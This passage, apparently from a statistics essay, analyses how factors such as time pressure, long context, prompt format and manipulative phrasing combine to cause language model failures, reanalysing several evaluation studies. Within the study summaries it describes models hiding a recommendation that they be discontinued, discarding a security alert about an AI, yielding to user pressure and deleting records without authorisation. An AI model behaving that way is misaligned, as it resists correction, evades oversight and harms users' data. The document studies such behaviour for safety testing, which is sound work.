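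Berzuini and Dawid (2013), in *Stochastic Mechanistic Interaction*, doubt that this extension covers every case, because it assumes that the factors do not affect the random circumstances. They are unsure whether it can handle a random intermediate step that the factors change. The reasoning that a language model writes before it acts is such a step, because it is sampled and time pressure can change it.

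Berzuini and Dawid define mechanistic interaction without using individual outcomes. They imagine two bowlers aiming at pins. If giving one bowler a bigger ball doesn't affect the other's performance, their probabilities of missing multiply, as a model's success probabilities do in a noisy-OR. Factors interact mechanistically if the joint success probability is lower than this rule gives. In the database example it is 78.5%, and the rule gives 91.2%, so the factors interact.

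Their main theorem also helps with pooled benchmarks. Suppose neither factor lowers the failure rate of any item. If success probabilities multiplied within every item, the pooled rates could not have a positive interaction in percentage points. A positive pooled interaction on that scale therefore shows a mechanistic interaction in at least one item. A pooled interaction in log-odds doesn't show this, because it can arise when no item has a mechanistic interaction. The conclusion is about probabilities, so it doesn't depend on what an individual run would have done under other conditions.

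### Three or more factors

The union bound extends to any number of factors. Any run that fails with all k factors either needs all of them or would also fail with one of them missing. The share of runs that need all k is therefore at least

(rate with all k factors) − (sum of the k rates with one factor missing).

VanderWeele and Richardson prove a stronger version for factors that never prevent a failure. For three factors, the minimum share is

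p111 − p110 − p101 − p011 + (any two of p100, p010 and p001).

In the example where 10% of runs fail with any one of three conditions, this gives 10 − 30 + 20 = 0, although the three-way interaction is +10 points. A positive three-way interaction therefore does not by itself establish a joint cause, even if no factor ever prevents a failure. The interaction must be larger than the smallest of the three factors' individual effects.

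For more factors, the stronger formula adds back k − 1 of the rates with two factors missing. The missing pairs must connect all the factors without forming a loop. The next table applies both formulas to the five-factor example. In rows with fewer than five factors, the others are absent. The last column shows the actual share if each run has a single random threshold and fails when its latent propensity crosses that threshold.

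| Factors | Rate with all of them | Rate with one missing | Minimum share | Minimum if no factor prevents failures | Share under a single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36% | 0.06% | 0.24% | 0.25% | 0.30% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.36% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 11.5% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 43.7% | 11.5% | None (−13.6%) | None (−5.2%) | 32.3% |

The minimum is positive for three and four factors, so some runs need three factors at once to fail and others need four, even though the effects add exactly in log-odds. For five factors the minimum is negative, because the five failure rates with one factor missing sum to 57.4%, more than the 43.7% with all five present. Runs that would fail with only four factors could therefore account for every failure, at least if factors sometimes prevent failures. Under a single threshold, however, nearly a third of all runs need all five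 factors to fail.

The bound becomes less useful as factors are added, because the rate with all k factors must exceed k times the average rate with one factor missing. With five factors, this is impossible once that average reaches 20%, since the rate would have to exceed 100%. The method works best for failures that are rare until the last condition is added.

### Failures that always or never happen

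Some failures are all or nothing. At temperature 0, for example, a model might fail a task whenever conditions A, B and C all hold and pass it otherwise. This pattern can arise even if the conditions' effects simply add up. If each condition contributes one point and the task fails when the total exceeds 2.5, the model fails only when all three conditions hold.

*Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018) defines a threshold function as a yes/no rule that gives each condition a weight, which may be negative, and returns "yes" exactly when the weights of the conditions present add up to more than a threshold.

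A steep logistic curve has almost the same effect. If the log-odds of failure start at −50 and each condition adds 20, the failure rate is about 0.005% with two conditions and 99.995% with three. A hundred runs with two conditions would almost certainly all succeed, so the tester would conclude that the failure needs all three. That conclusion would be right for practical purposes, even though the interaction in log-odds is zero.

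If the rates were exactly 0% and 100%, no change of scale could remove the interaction. A latent additive score could still produce those rates, because all scores on the same side of a threshold give the same rate.

Other rules cannot come from an additive score. Suppose a model deletes records under time pressure in a long context (A and B), or when table names are ambiguous and the search tool is broken (C and D), but no other pair of these conditions is enough. Call the weights a, b, c and d, and the threshold t. The two failing pairs require

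a + b > t and c + d > t, so a + b + c + d > 2t.

But the model passes with A and C, and with B and D, which requires

a + c ≤ t and b + d ≤ t, so a + b + c + d ≤ 2t.

Both can't be true, so no such weights exist.

The same method works for exclusive-or, where the model fails if exactly one of A and B holds. Because the model fails with A alone and with B alone, a > t and b > t, so a + b > 2t. Because it succeeds when neither holds and when both hold, 0 ≤ t and a + b ≤ t, so a + b ≤ 2t, which is again a contradiction.

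Each proof compares two failing settings with two passing settings that contain the same conditions in total. Elgot's theorem, which *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions* (2026) uses for the same purpose, extends this comparison to a complete test. A rule is a threshold function if and only if no list of failing settings contains the same conditions in total as an equally long list of passing settings, with repeats allowed in both lists.

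If no condition prevents failure, three conditions allow 20 possible rules. All 20 are threshold functions, so no all-or-nothing experiment with three such conditions can rule out an additive score. With four conditions, 150 of the 168 possible rules are threshold functions. In each of the other 18, the conditions can be split into two pairs that each cause failure, such as AB and CD, and also into two pairs neither of which does, such as AC and BD.

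The comparison also works when failures are random. If replacing B with C lowers the failure rate when A is present but raises it when D is present, no increasing function of an additive score can fit the rates. With 100 runs per combination and failure rates of 20% for AB and CD and 5% for AC and BD, both changes would be statistically significant (z = 3.3).

### Evidence for each claim

For k conditions that a tester suspects of causing a failure together, the three claims call for different cells and different comparisons.

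| Claim | Cells to run | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction of order k | All 2^k | A k-way term clearly different from zero on a stated scale | A precise estimate near zero on that scale |
| Every condition is necessary | The full combination and the k cells with one condition missing | No failures in many runs of each cell with one condition missing | One confirmed failure with a condition missing |
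| The conditions are a joint cause | The full combination and the k cells with one condition missing | A full rate greater than the sum of the other k rates | A full rate no higher than one of the others, if no condition prevents failures |

A tester interested in necessity or joint causes can therefore skip most of the factorial experiment. With five conditions, the tester needs only six of the 32 cells, so the same budget allows more than five times as many runs per cell.

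## Language model experiments recalculated on several scales

Few factorial experiments on language models report interactions on more than one scale, but some report enough numbers for a reader to convert the results to other scales. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 short Python problems and varied three features of the prompt.

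| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Output format | Free-form code, JSON, XML |
| Persona | None, generic developer, senior Python developer ("expert") |
| Urgency | None, a request for thoroughness ("moderate"), a production outage with jobs at risk ("extreme") |

The models gave 22,140 answers across the 27 combinations. An answer counted as correct if its code passed every test for the problem, and problems had about 764 tests on average. Four of the models ran at temperature 0 and answered each problem once per combination.

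In GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, prompts with all three constraints usually did worse than adding their individual effects would predict. The largest shortfall was 12.2 percentage points, in GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The two GPT-4.1 models showed no such pattern. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that tests of single constraints can't predict how compound prompts behave.

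They call the shortfall a three-way interaction, but they calculate it from only five cells:

accuracy with all three − (sum of the three single-constraint accuracies) + 2 × baseline accuracy.

This is the total departure from the sum of the single effects. It includes the three two-way interactions and the three-way interaction. Calculating the three-way interaction on its own also requires the cells with two constraints.

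### The largest shortfall on four scales

The paper does not report the following figures, which are recalculated from its published tables. It gives the additive prediction for every triple and the accuracy of JSON alone and extreme urgency alone, so the other single-constraint accuracies can be found by subtraction. For example, the additive prediction for JSON, expert and extreme is 86.0%, or 141 problems solved. JSON alone adds 9 problems to the baseline of 121 and extreme urgency alone adds 15, for a total of 145, so the expert persona must lower the count by 4.

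| GPT-4o-mini prompt | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 121 | 73.8% |
| JSON | 130 | 79.3% |
| XML | 133 | 81.1% |
| Generic persona | 115 | 70.1% |
| Expert persona | 117 | 71.3% |
| Moderate urgency | 135 | 82.3% |
| Extreme urgency | 136 | 82.9% |

With JSON, expert and moderate together, the model solved 120 problems, or 73.2%. The four null models predict almost the same higher figure.

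| Effects add in | Predicted accuracy | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 85.4% | −12.2 points |
| Log success probability | 85.5% | −12.3 points |
| Log failure probability | 84.7% | −11.5 points |
| Log-odds | 84.8% | −11.7 points |

The choice among these scales therefore explains almost none of the gap. The single effects are modest and one has the opposite sign, so the predictions stay in a range where the curves relating the scales are nearly straight. The gap also keeps its sign in log-odds for the other seven triples.

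| Combination | Observed accuracy | Shortfall in points | Shortfall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, expert, moderate | 73.2% | −12.2 | −0.72 |
| JSON, generic, moderate | 73.2% | −11.0 | −0.66 |
| JSON, expert, extreme | 75.6% | −10.4 | −0.63 |
| JSON, generic, extreme | 75.6% | −9.1 | −0.57 |
| XML, expert, moderate | 79.3% | −7.9 | −0.50 |
| XML, generic, moderate | 81.7% | −4.3 | −0.28 |
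| XML, generic, extreme | 83.5% | −3.0 | −0.20 |
| XML, expert, extreme | 84.8% | −3.0 | −0.16 |

Jadhav and colleagues describe the largest shortfall as a degradation that corresponds to about 20 more failed problems out of 164. That figure is relative to a prediction, and the compound prompt solved only one fewer problem than the plain prompt. JSON and moderate urgency each helped on their own, but combining them removed both benefits.

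### A two-way interaction behind the three-way label

The paper also reports the average accuracy over the nine cells at each level of each factor. Subtracting the known cells gives the totals for the missing two-constraint cells, of which there are four for each pair of factors. These totals are enough to split GPT-4o-mini's average shortfall of 7.6 points into its parts.

| Constraints present | Average accuracy | Predicted by adding single effects | Average interaction in points |
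|---|---|---|---|
| Format and urgency | 79.0% | 89.0% | −10.0 |
| Format and persona | 78.5% | 77.1% | +1.3 |
| Persona and urgency | 80.6% | 79.6% | +1.1 |

These three interactions add up to −7.6 points, the entire average shortfall. The three-way interaction itself averages between 0 and 0.2 points, depending on how the paper rounded its averages. Individual triples may still have a three-way interaction, since positive and negative values could cancel in the average. In GPT-4o, the same calculation gives an average three-way interaction of about +1 point, although the average shortfall is 4.2 points.

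The main problem is that format instructions and urgency don't help much together. Adding log-odds instead of percentages lowers the prediction for those four cells from 89.0% to 87.2%, which removes less than a fifth of the 10-point gap. Overlap explains more of it. If a format instruction and an urgent message lead the model to solve the same additional problems, the pair should do no better than the better of the two alone. In all four cells that is the urgent message, which averages 82.6%. Complete overlap would therefore account for 6.4 points, and only the remaining 3.6 would suggest that the constraints interfere with each other.

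This somewhat weakens the paper's practical conclusion. Single-constraint tests were misleading for GPT-4o-mini, but testing pairs of constraints would have revealed most of the problem, at least on average.

### Whether any scale removes the shortfall

The four null models cover only four of the possible scales. Considered alone, the largest shortfall is compatible with additive effects on some increasing scale, though a strange one. The model solved 120 problems with the triple and 121 at baseline, so on that scale the small loss from the expert persona (121 to 117) would have to outweigh the combined gains from JSON and moderate urgency.

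The XML results rule this out. XML with the expert persona and extreme urgency solved 139 problems, against 136 for extreme urgency alone, so on an additive scale the gain from XML must be larger than the loss from the persona. Moderate urgency alone solved 135 problems and XML alone solved 133, so the gain from moderate urgency must be larger than the gain from XML, and therefore larger than the loss from the persona. That loss therefore can't outweigh the combined gains from moderate urgency and JSON. If the observed order is right, no increasing scale makes all the effects additive. But the argument depends on differences of one, three and two problems.

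In a simpler comparison with larger margins, adding the expert persona and extreme urgency to a JSON prompt reduced the number of problems solved from 130 to 124, while adding them to an XML prompt raised it from 133 to 139. If the effects of format and these constraints were additive on any scale, the constraints would change accuracy in the same direction in both formats.

Even a difference of six problems may be noise. The published odds ratio comparing JSON alone with the combination of JSON, expert and moderate implies that 18 problems went from pass to fail and 8 from fail to pass. If about 26 problems also flip in the comparisons with extreme urgency, chance would produce differences with a standard deviation of about five. Each of the two changes would then have a one-sided p-value of about 0.12, so the data suggest a reversal but don't establish one.

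Even a real reversal would not prove that the constraints affect each other inside the model. A problem counts as solved only if the code passes every test, and such a cut-off can create an interaction even when the underlying effects are additive, as rounding did in the study of personas by Rahul and colleagues.

### Eight shortfalls with one baseline

All eight triples in GPT-4o-mini fell short of their predictions, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because all eight predictions use the same baseline cell, which the formula counts twice. Each extra problem solved at baseline would lower every prediction by two problems. With 127 problems solved instead of 121, the average shortfall would shrink from 7.6 points to 0.3. The baseline's plain prompt was run only once, in one wording, and the 26 flips between two other prompts suggest that a different wording could easily have changed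 its score by six problems.

The interaction between format and urgency is less sensitive to the baseline, because the baseline appears only once in its formula. With 127 problems solved at baseline, the interaction would still average −6.3 points.

The paper's significance tests don't test for interactions either. They compare pairs of prompts problem by problem. In GPT-4o-mini, extreme urgency alone beat the combination of JSON, expert persona and moderate urgency (p = 0.004). This compares the best single constraint with the worst triple, and it would come out the same way if JSON and the expert persona were harmful without interacting. The most significant result in GPT-4o compares moderate urgency alone with a prompt that has JSON, a generic persona and no urgency, which isn't a triple.

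Testing the largest shortfall (−12.2 points) requires its standard error. If the five cells used separate samples of problems, the standard error would be 9.5 points, and a shortfall of this size would be unremarkable, especially as the largest of eight. Using the same problems in every cell reduces the standard error, perhaps considerably, but calculating the reduction requires the result for each problem.

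### Ceilings in the other models

The scale matters more for GPT-4o because its predicted accuracies are closer to 100%. The baseline prompt solved 130 problems, and adding moderate urgency alone raised that to 144. The tables give only the sum of the separate effects of XML and the expert persona, a gain of 11 problems, but the best and worst accuracies reported for GPT-4o show that the persona alone changed the total by at most three problems in either direction. For the prompt that combines XML, the expert persona and moderate urgency, adding the effects in percentage points predicts 94.5% accuracy. Adding them in log-odds predicts about 92%, however the 11 problems are divided between XML and the persona. The observed accuracy was 87.8%, so the 100% ceiling explains a little over a third of the 6.7-point shortfall from the percentage-point prediction.

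The GPT-4.1 models started at 87.2% and 89.6% accuracy, and their average accuracy differed by no more than 1.6 points between the levels of any factor. Jadhav and colleagues take the lack of shortfalls as evidence that these models resist compound constraints, perhaps because OpenAI trained them to follow instructions closely. That may be right, but the small single effects could also explain the lack of shortfalls, because an interaction caused by overlap or by a curved scale grows with the single effects.

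The paper leaves o3-mini, a reasoning model, out of its interaction analysis. The model's baseline accuracy was only 59.8%, and single constraints raised it by 20 to 30 points. Adding three gains of 20 points would predict almost 120% accuracy, and Jadhav and colleagues reasonably call the resulting interaction uninterpretable. Adding the same gains in log-odds keeps the prediction below 100%, but it would still be 96% or more, and the best of all 27 prompts reached 91.5%. The ceiling built into the log-odds scale therefore isn't enough to explain the results. Every prompt with at least one constraint scored between 77% and 92%, so the results look more like a case in which any one of several conditions is sufficient. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a fixed output format complements the model's hidden reasoning, but a fault specific to the plain prompt would produce much the same pattern.

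### Logistic coefficients without failure rates

An, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?*, fitted interaction terms directly. They tested six models on about 30,000 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. The system prompt told the model to put either accuracy or the user's satisfaction first. The user's message could contain any of four kinds of manipulative phrasing: orders to obey, insults, approval that depended on the answer, and "reality denial", which told the model to ignore facts that contradicted the user. The experiment included all 32 combinations of system prompt and phrasing.

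In one version the user also suggested a wrong answer, and a second language model judged whether the tested model gave in to it. For each tested model, An and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with an interaction between the system prompt and each of the four kinds of phrasing. The regression set the other 22 possible interactions among the five factors to zero, including all those between two kinds of phrasing.

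The regression codes the levels of each factor as −1 and +1, so the effect of switching a factor on is twice its coefficient, and the interaction as defined for a two-by-two table is four times the printed interaction coefficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coefficient of −0.54 for the interaction between the system prompt and reality denial is therefore an interaction of −2.15 in log-odds.

An and colleagues describe the three smaller Qwen3 models as nearly additive when the outcome is giving in. In Qwen3-8B, the user-pleasing system prompt adds 1.64 to the log-odds of giving in and reality denial adds 1.59, with no significant interaction. The published tables omit the intercept, so readers cannot convert these effects to percentage points. The next table shows two possibilities, with the interaction in log-odds set to zero.

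| Neither | User-pleasing prompt | Reality denial | Both | Interaction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 20% | 57% | +20 |
| 60% | 89% | 88% | 97% | −19 |

The published coefficients are compatible with two influences strongly amplifying or strongly dampening each other. Reporting each model's intercept would have shown which occurred.

A reversal of direction doesn't depend on the scale, so readers can identify one without knowing the intercept. Combining the main coefficient for reality denial with its interaction coefficient gives its effect under each system prompt.

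| Model | Odds of giving in multiply by, accuracy first | Odds of giving in multiply by, user's satisfaction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.1 | 0.53 |

An and colleagues say that Gemini's system prompt can suppress the effect of some phrasing. In the fitted model, the system prompt can also reverse an effect. Reality denial makes Gemini more likely to give in under one system prompt and less likely under the other, so the interaction is non-removable. The tables mark which coefficients are significant but give no standard errors, so the two opposite effects can't be tested separately. The result could also depend on interactions omitted from the regression, which has no term to let the effect of reality denial differ with and without insults.

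### An additive model with twelve factors

With more factors, researchers can't test every combination and have to assume something about the factors' joint effects. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, measured how often 23 language models acted against people's intentions in 11 simulated settings. In one, an assistant that sorted workplace messages could hide a recommendation that it be discontinued. In another, a spam filter could discard a security alert about an AI.

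Twelve factors varied in most of these settings. They included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with the humans' goals, whether someone threatened to replace the model, and whether the system prompt warned against misaligned behaviour. Each factor had two to eight values, giving about 7.4 million combinations. The study collected 628,653 runs, or about 2,500 for each model in each setting, so nearly every combination went untested.

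Järviniemi and colleagues drew the value of each factor at random for every run and fitted an additive model:

log-odds of the unsanctioned action = b + c1(F1) + c2(F2) + … + c12(F12).

Here b is a baseline and each c is the contribution of one factor's value. This model has 41 effects to estimate besides the baseline, and including every two-way interaction would add another 734.

Järviniemi and colleagues argue for log-odds because they regard a rise from 1% to 5% as much more significant than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points. The first rise multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by 1.2. Changes from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, and they consider it desirable to treat these changes as equal. This is a reason to report each effect as an odds ratio, but it gives no reason to expect two effects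 to add in log-odds, because that depends on how the models behave.

Kutomanov (2026) also chooses log-odds in *Instruction Capacity*, but for a different reason. A sum of contributions can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, while log-odds have no limits. Kutomanov had GPT-4o mini replace listed words in meaningless text and scored 642,430 individual replacements. The statistical model adds the effects of factors such as text length and the number of rules in log-odds, and it gives each request its own random shift because some requests are harder than others. Kutomanov warns that the coefficients for a typical request are not comparable with those for the pooled success rate. Benchmark averages have the same pooling problem. Log-odds usefully avoid impossible predictions, but the probit scale does so just as well, and neither scale guarantees that the effects add.

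### The search for interactions and the check on fit

In an appendix to the propensity study, Järviniemi and colleagues report a brief search for interactions. One of the twelve factors was whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything. They tested whether this mattered more when the model had a goal, when nobody would review its actions, or under particular instructions about how to reason. They found no significant interactions and did not search further. They expected interactions to be smaller than main effects and harder to estimate, and thought many would average out across models and settings.

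Those are sensible reasons to spend effort elsewhere, but the null result rules out very little. All the tests involved a factor with a small effect of its own. The study also oversampled conditions likely to cause unsanctioned behaviour, in order to see more of it, and this made interactions harder to detect. Only 11% of runs had no stated goal and 15% had an ineffective action, so fewer than 2% had both, an average of about 40 runs per model and setting. A pooled analysis would also miss an interaction that is positive in one setting and negative in another, because the two effects would average out.

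The study contains clear evidence that effects vary between settings. In a scenario about buying computer chips, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost never disobeyed the user unless their own goal conflicted with the humans' goal. When the researchers excluded this scenario and three others in which the right behaviour was debatable, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly among the more capable half of the models. A pooled statistical model with one coefficient per factor can't represent such differences between settings. The direction of effects was more consistent than their size. When goal instructions or conflicts had a significant effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time.

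A second appendix measures how well the additive model fits. For a few pairs of language model and setting, the researchers reran a random subset of configurations until each had 30 runs. This let them estimate how unpredictable the behaviour remains when the whole configuration is known. The configuration could in principle explain the rest of the unpredictability. An additive model with the twelve factors, factors specific to each setting, and a separate effect for each possible goal explained roughly half of that explainable part on average. The model with only the twelve factors often explained much less.

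The other half is not necessarily due to interactions, since effects might add on a scale other than log-odds or the statistical model might lack a variable. Järviniemi and colleagues believe a missing variable explains one of the poor fits. In that case, a random seed chose which transcripts the language model had to review, and the choice strongly affected its behaviour. The estimates are also rough, since one exceeds 100%.

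A better fit wouldn't have ruled out strong interactions, either. Suppose two factors are each present in half of all runs, and the failure rate is 2% unless both are present, when it is 50%. The best additive logistic model still captures 93% of the unpredictability that the factors can explain. It predicts a rate close to the truth when both factors are present (48%), but it predicts 0.2% when neither is present and 3.8% when only one is, although the true rate in those cases is 2%. A better way to look for interactions is to add specific two-way terms and check whether they improve predictions for configurations left out of the fit.

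### Predicting untested combinations from pairs

Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) made that kind of prediction in *TESTIFAI*, but for classifiers instead of chat models. Four of their five systems classified or detected objects in images. The fifth, a small language model called RoBERTa, judged whether two questions meant the same thing. The factors were distortions such as blur or typing errors, each either absent or applied at one of five strengths. Three distortions give 216 cells, of which one is undistorted, 15 have one distortion, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

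The paper starts from the null model in which success probabilities multiply. If accuracy is 90%, 80% and 70% under three separate distortions, the null model predicts 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% when all three are applied together. A chi-square test then compares such predictions with the observed accuracies, and distortions that pass would need no further combined runs.

The example leaves out the division by baseline accuracy. RoBERTa was right 91.2% of the time with no distortion. Three edits with no effect would leave it at 91.2%, but the rule as printed predicts 75.9%, so a tester who applied it would find a strong interaction between edits that do nothing. Dividing by the square of the baseline accuracy corrects the prediction. The chi-square test will also reject independence too often, because it treats the predictions as exact when they come from measured accuracies that have errors.

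For the paper's main results, Arif and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, instead of the product rule. They trained it on the cells with at most two distortions and used it to predict the rest. This method assumes no particular link function. They report an average error of less than 7% over groups of cells, with 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier. In the group where all three distortions were strong, the largest error was about 11 percentage points.

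More than 90% of the errors for single cells were within 10 points, but this figure includes all 216 cells, 91 of which were used for training. If all the larger errors were in the 125 cells not used for training, up to 17% of those cells would be off by more than 10 points. The experiments compare ways of choosing the training cells but don't compare the forest with a corrected product rule or an additive logistic regression. They therefore don't show whether the forest learned about interactions or whether a simple scale would have predicted just as well.

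A forest also can't predict a failure rate higher than the highest in its training cells, because it averages outcomes it has already seen. This matters when failures are rare. In the five-factor example where each factor multiplies the odds of failure by six, a forest trained on cells with up to two factors would never predict more than 0.36%. The true rate with all five is 43.7%, which an additive logistic model would predict correctly. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that their method can go wrong when results for pairs of distortions don't indicate what happens in larger combinations. They found that adding a modest number of three-distortion tests improved predictions for four distortions, and they recommend reserving part of the budget for such tests when a tester suspects that several distortions act together.

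## Arguments over which scale to use and how to report it

Researchers have defended five rules for choosing a scale. They disagree partly because they use the same failure rates for different purposes. Some want to learn about a hidden propensity, some want to count failures, and others want to predict the failure rates of untested combinations.

### Interpreting only non-removable interactions

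The most cautious rule is to interpret an interaction only if no increasing change of scale can remove it. The rule follows from Loftus's argument that nobody knows the curve relating a measured rate to the hidden quantity behind it. In practice, it mostly means checking whether the effect of one factor reverses direction when the other factor changes.

Reversals, where an effect changes direction between groups or conditions, are worth finding because an average can hide them. Berrington de González and Cox describe a British study in which women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone replacement therapy had a 54% higher risk of endometrial cancer, while obese women who had used it had a 33% lower risk. An average over both groups would be a poor guide for either. *SameFact* (2026), a study of how language models respond to the same safety facts in different interfaces, reports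 a similar reversal in Mistral. Changing from one set of choices to the other raised the sensitivity of the model's first action by 9.7 percentage points under one framing and lowered it by 18.3 points under the other, for an average effect of −4.3 points.

However, the rule discards a lot of information. Suppose that in two experiments a model fails 1% of the time with neither factor and 5% of the time with either one alone. With both factors, it fails 5.1% of the time in the first experiment and 90% in the second. The four rates have the same order in both experiments, so some rescaling makes the effects additive in each, and the rule forbids interpreting either interaction. Yet in the second experiment, at least 90 − 5 − 5 = 80% of runs fail with both factors but would not fail with either alone, and rescaling does not change that percentage.

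Failure rates carry more information than their order. A rate of zero means no failures, 2% means twice as many failures as 1%, and the rates of two kinds of failure add up if no run can have both. A rule that allows any increasing rescaling ignores this information. Berrington de González and Cox object that under such a rule only reversals would count as evidence of interaction, and researchers would miss important results because reversals are relatively rare. Reversals should be even rarer in safety tests, where testers often choose factors because they expect each one to cause failures.

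A defender can reasonably reply that the rule concerns hidden quantities and was never meant for counts of failures, but this makes the rule much narrower. Testers would need a non-removable interaction, or a reason to believe in a particular curve relating propensity to failure rate, to claim that a long context makes the model's propensity to fail more sensitive to time pressure. They wouldn't need either one to claim only that long context and time pressure together produce more failures than their separate effects add up to.

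### Log-odds by default

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and counting successes instead of failures changes only their sign. Asiaee and colleagues call them a "principled default" for drug responses that lie between 0 and 1, partly because the log-odds scale evens out the noise near those limits. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer log-odds because each doubling of the odds counts as an equally large change.

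Some evidence also suggests that effects vary less between settings on the odds-ratio scale. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 medical meta-analyses. Effects differed significantly between the pooled studies in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as differences in risk, but in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that tests on the odds-ratio scale may have less power to detect differences.

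This kind of stability would be useful in safety testing, where baseline rates are often artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their scenarios, so they modified the scenarios to produce more. Neither the resulting rates nor effects measured in percentage points should be expected to hold in deployment. An odds ratio may be more likely to carry over, but this still needs to be checked.

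Some software sets a default scale based on the format of the ratings. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for factorial tests of AI systems with several components. The tool fits a logistic model to yes/no ratings, a related model to ordered categories, and a linear model to numerical ratings. This is sensible statistical practice, but the format of a rating doesn't determine how two causes combine.

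A more serious objection is that log-odds mix the strength of an effect with the amount of noise. If one context is noisier than another, the same shift in the hidden propensity changes the log-odds less in the noisier context. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of social networks, calls this a "scaling-induced" interaction.

A language model's temperature setting does this. The model divides its raw scores by the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Suppose one token determines whether the model deletes a record or asks first. The score for deleting is 2 below the score for asking, and time pressure raises the score for deleting by 1.

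| | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No time pressure | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Time pressure | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| Effect in log-odds | +2 | +1 |
| Effect in percentage points | +10.1 | +15.0 |

Time pressure changes the score equally at both temperatures, but the interaction is −1 in log-odds and +4.9 in percentage points. A long context might also make a model's behaviour noisier, and this would be much harder for a tester to notice than a change of temperature.

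Supporters of log-odds as the default scale mostly concede that, as Asiaee and colleagues write, no scale is universally correct for defining additivity. Their remaining argument is that a shared convention makes studies easier to compare, which is a reasonable use for a default.

### Probabilities, because harm is counted in failures

Epidemiologists have a simple argument for comparing differences in percentage points rather than ratios. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure five extra people in the second group and only three in the first, so anyone with only 100 doses should give them to the second group.

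They also give a real example. Oral contraceptives and a gene variant called factor V Leiden both raise the risk of blood clots, and their effects roughly multiply. An analyst who looks only at ratios finds no interaction and might conclude that carriers needn't worry more than other women about taking the pill. But carriers start with about seven times the risk, so the same ratio means the pill causes about seven times as many extra clots among carriers as among the same number of other women. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work in epidemiology favours the additive scale, partly because of its importance for public health.

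The database example, with failure rates of 1%, 5%, 5% and 21.5%, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a month, of which 1,000 are urgent and 1,000 have a long context. If no task is both, the company should expect 80 + 50 + 50 = 180 unauthorised deletions. If the same 1,000 tasks are both, it should expect 90 + 215 = 305. The difference of 125 is the interaction of 12.5 percentage points multiplied by those 1,000 tasks. If an analyst uses log-odds and reports that the interaction is zero, a manager could miss an easy way to prevent 125 deletions a month.

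Some language model researchers choose percentages because they are easy to read. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, asked GPT-5 to interpret a footnote in a 1975 article under six prompt settings and coded the 450 interpretations. He fitted linear models to the yes/no codes because their coefficients are differences in percentage points. One kind of interpretation appeared only 8 times and never in four of the six settings, so its log-odds would be undefined in those four.

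The usual objection to linear models is that they can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Simons's models avoid this because they include every interaction and so reproduce the average of each setting. This works only when the experiment has covered every combination, and a linear model without interactions can still predict impossible rates.

To predict the failure rate for an untested combination of conditions, a tester needs the scale on which effects add. Suppose the database example has a third condition of the same strength, and effects add in log-odds. The rate with all three conditions is then 58.8%. Even a tester who has measured every pair would predict only 50.5% by adding the single effects and two-way interactions in percentage points. The tester should predict in log-odds and then convert the result to a probability, because the company has to decide how many deletions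 it can accept.

### Letting the mechanism fix the scale

If researchers know how a failure comes about, they can derive the scale from that. *Annual Research Review* does this for a theory of developmental disorders in which early risk factors create a vulnerable group and later factors act on that group. Because the stages follow one another, the theory implies that effects multiply, so the article uses a multiplicative model to look for interactions, though it accepts that the additive scale is appropriate for public health.

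The mechanism is hard to know. VanderWeele and Knol point out that additive rates might come from a process in which either factor is enough to cause the disease, or from a multistage process in which the factors work against each other. The reporting guidelines in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* likewise warn that neither an additive nor a multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism. Berrington de González and Cox add that outside evidence favoring one scale is rarely available.

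Such evidence should be easier to get for language models than for diseases. In the two-stage version of the database example, the model deletes a record only if it loses track of the rule and then decides that the deletion can't wait. A tester can pause runs before the decision, ask the model to state the rule, and count how often it has lost track of it. The tester can also start other runs with the rule removed from the context and measure how often the model deletes the record. If a long context changes only the first rate and time pressure changes only the second, the tester has a good reason to multiply failure rates.

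The check isn't perfect, because a model may recite a rule that it would have ignored, and removing a rule may differ from losing track of it. Token probabilities can't always be checked. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) note in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a test of regional knowledge in 91 languages, that log-probabilities were unavailable for several of the commercial models they evaluated.

### Choosing the scale with the simplest description

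In 1964 the statisticians George Box and David Cox published a method for choosing a power transformation from the data, partly to make effects additive. John Tukey also encouraged analysts to re-express data until a simple description fitted. This approach is appealing because it can reduce the number of terms needed. In the five-factor example, where each factor multiplies the odds of failure by six, a baseline and five effects describe the failure rates exactly in log-odds, while a description in percentage points also needs 26 interactions.

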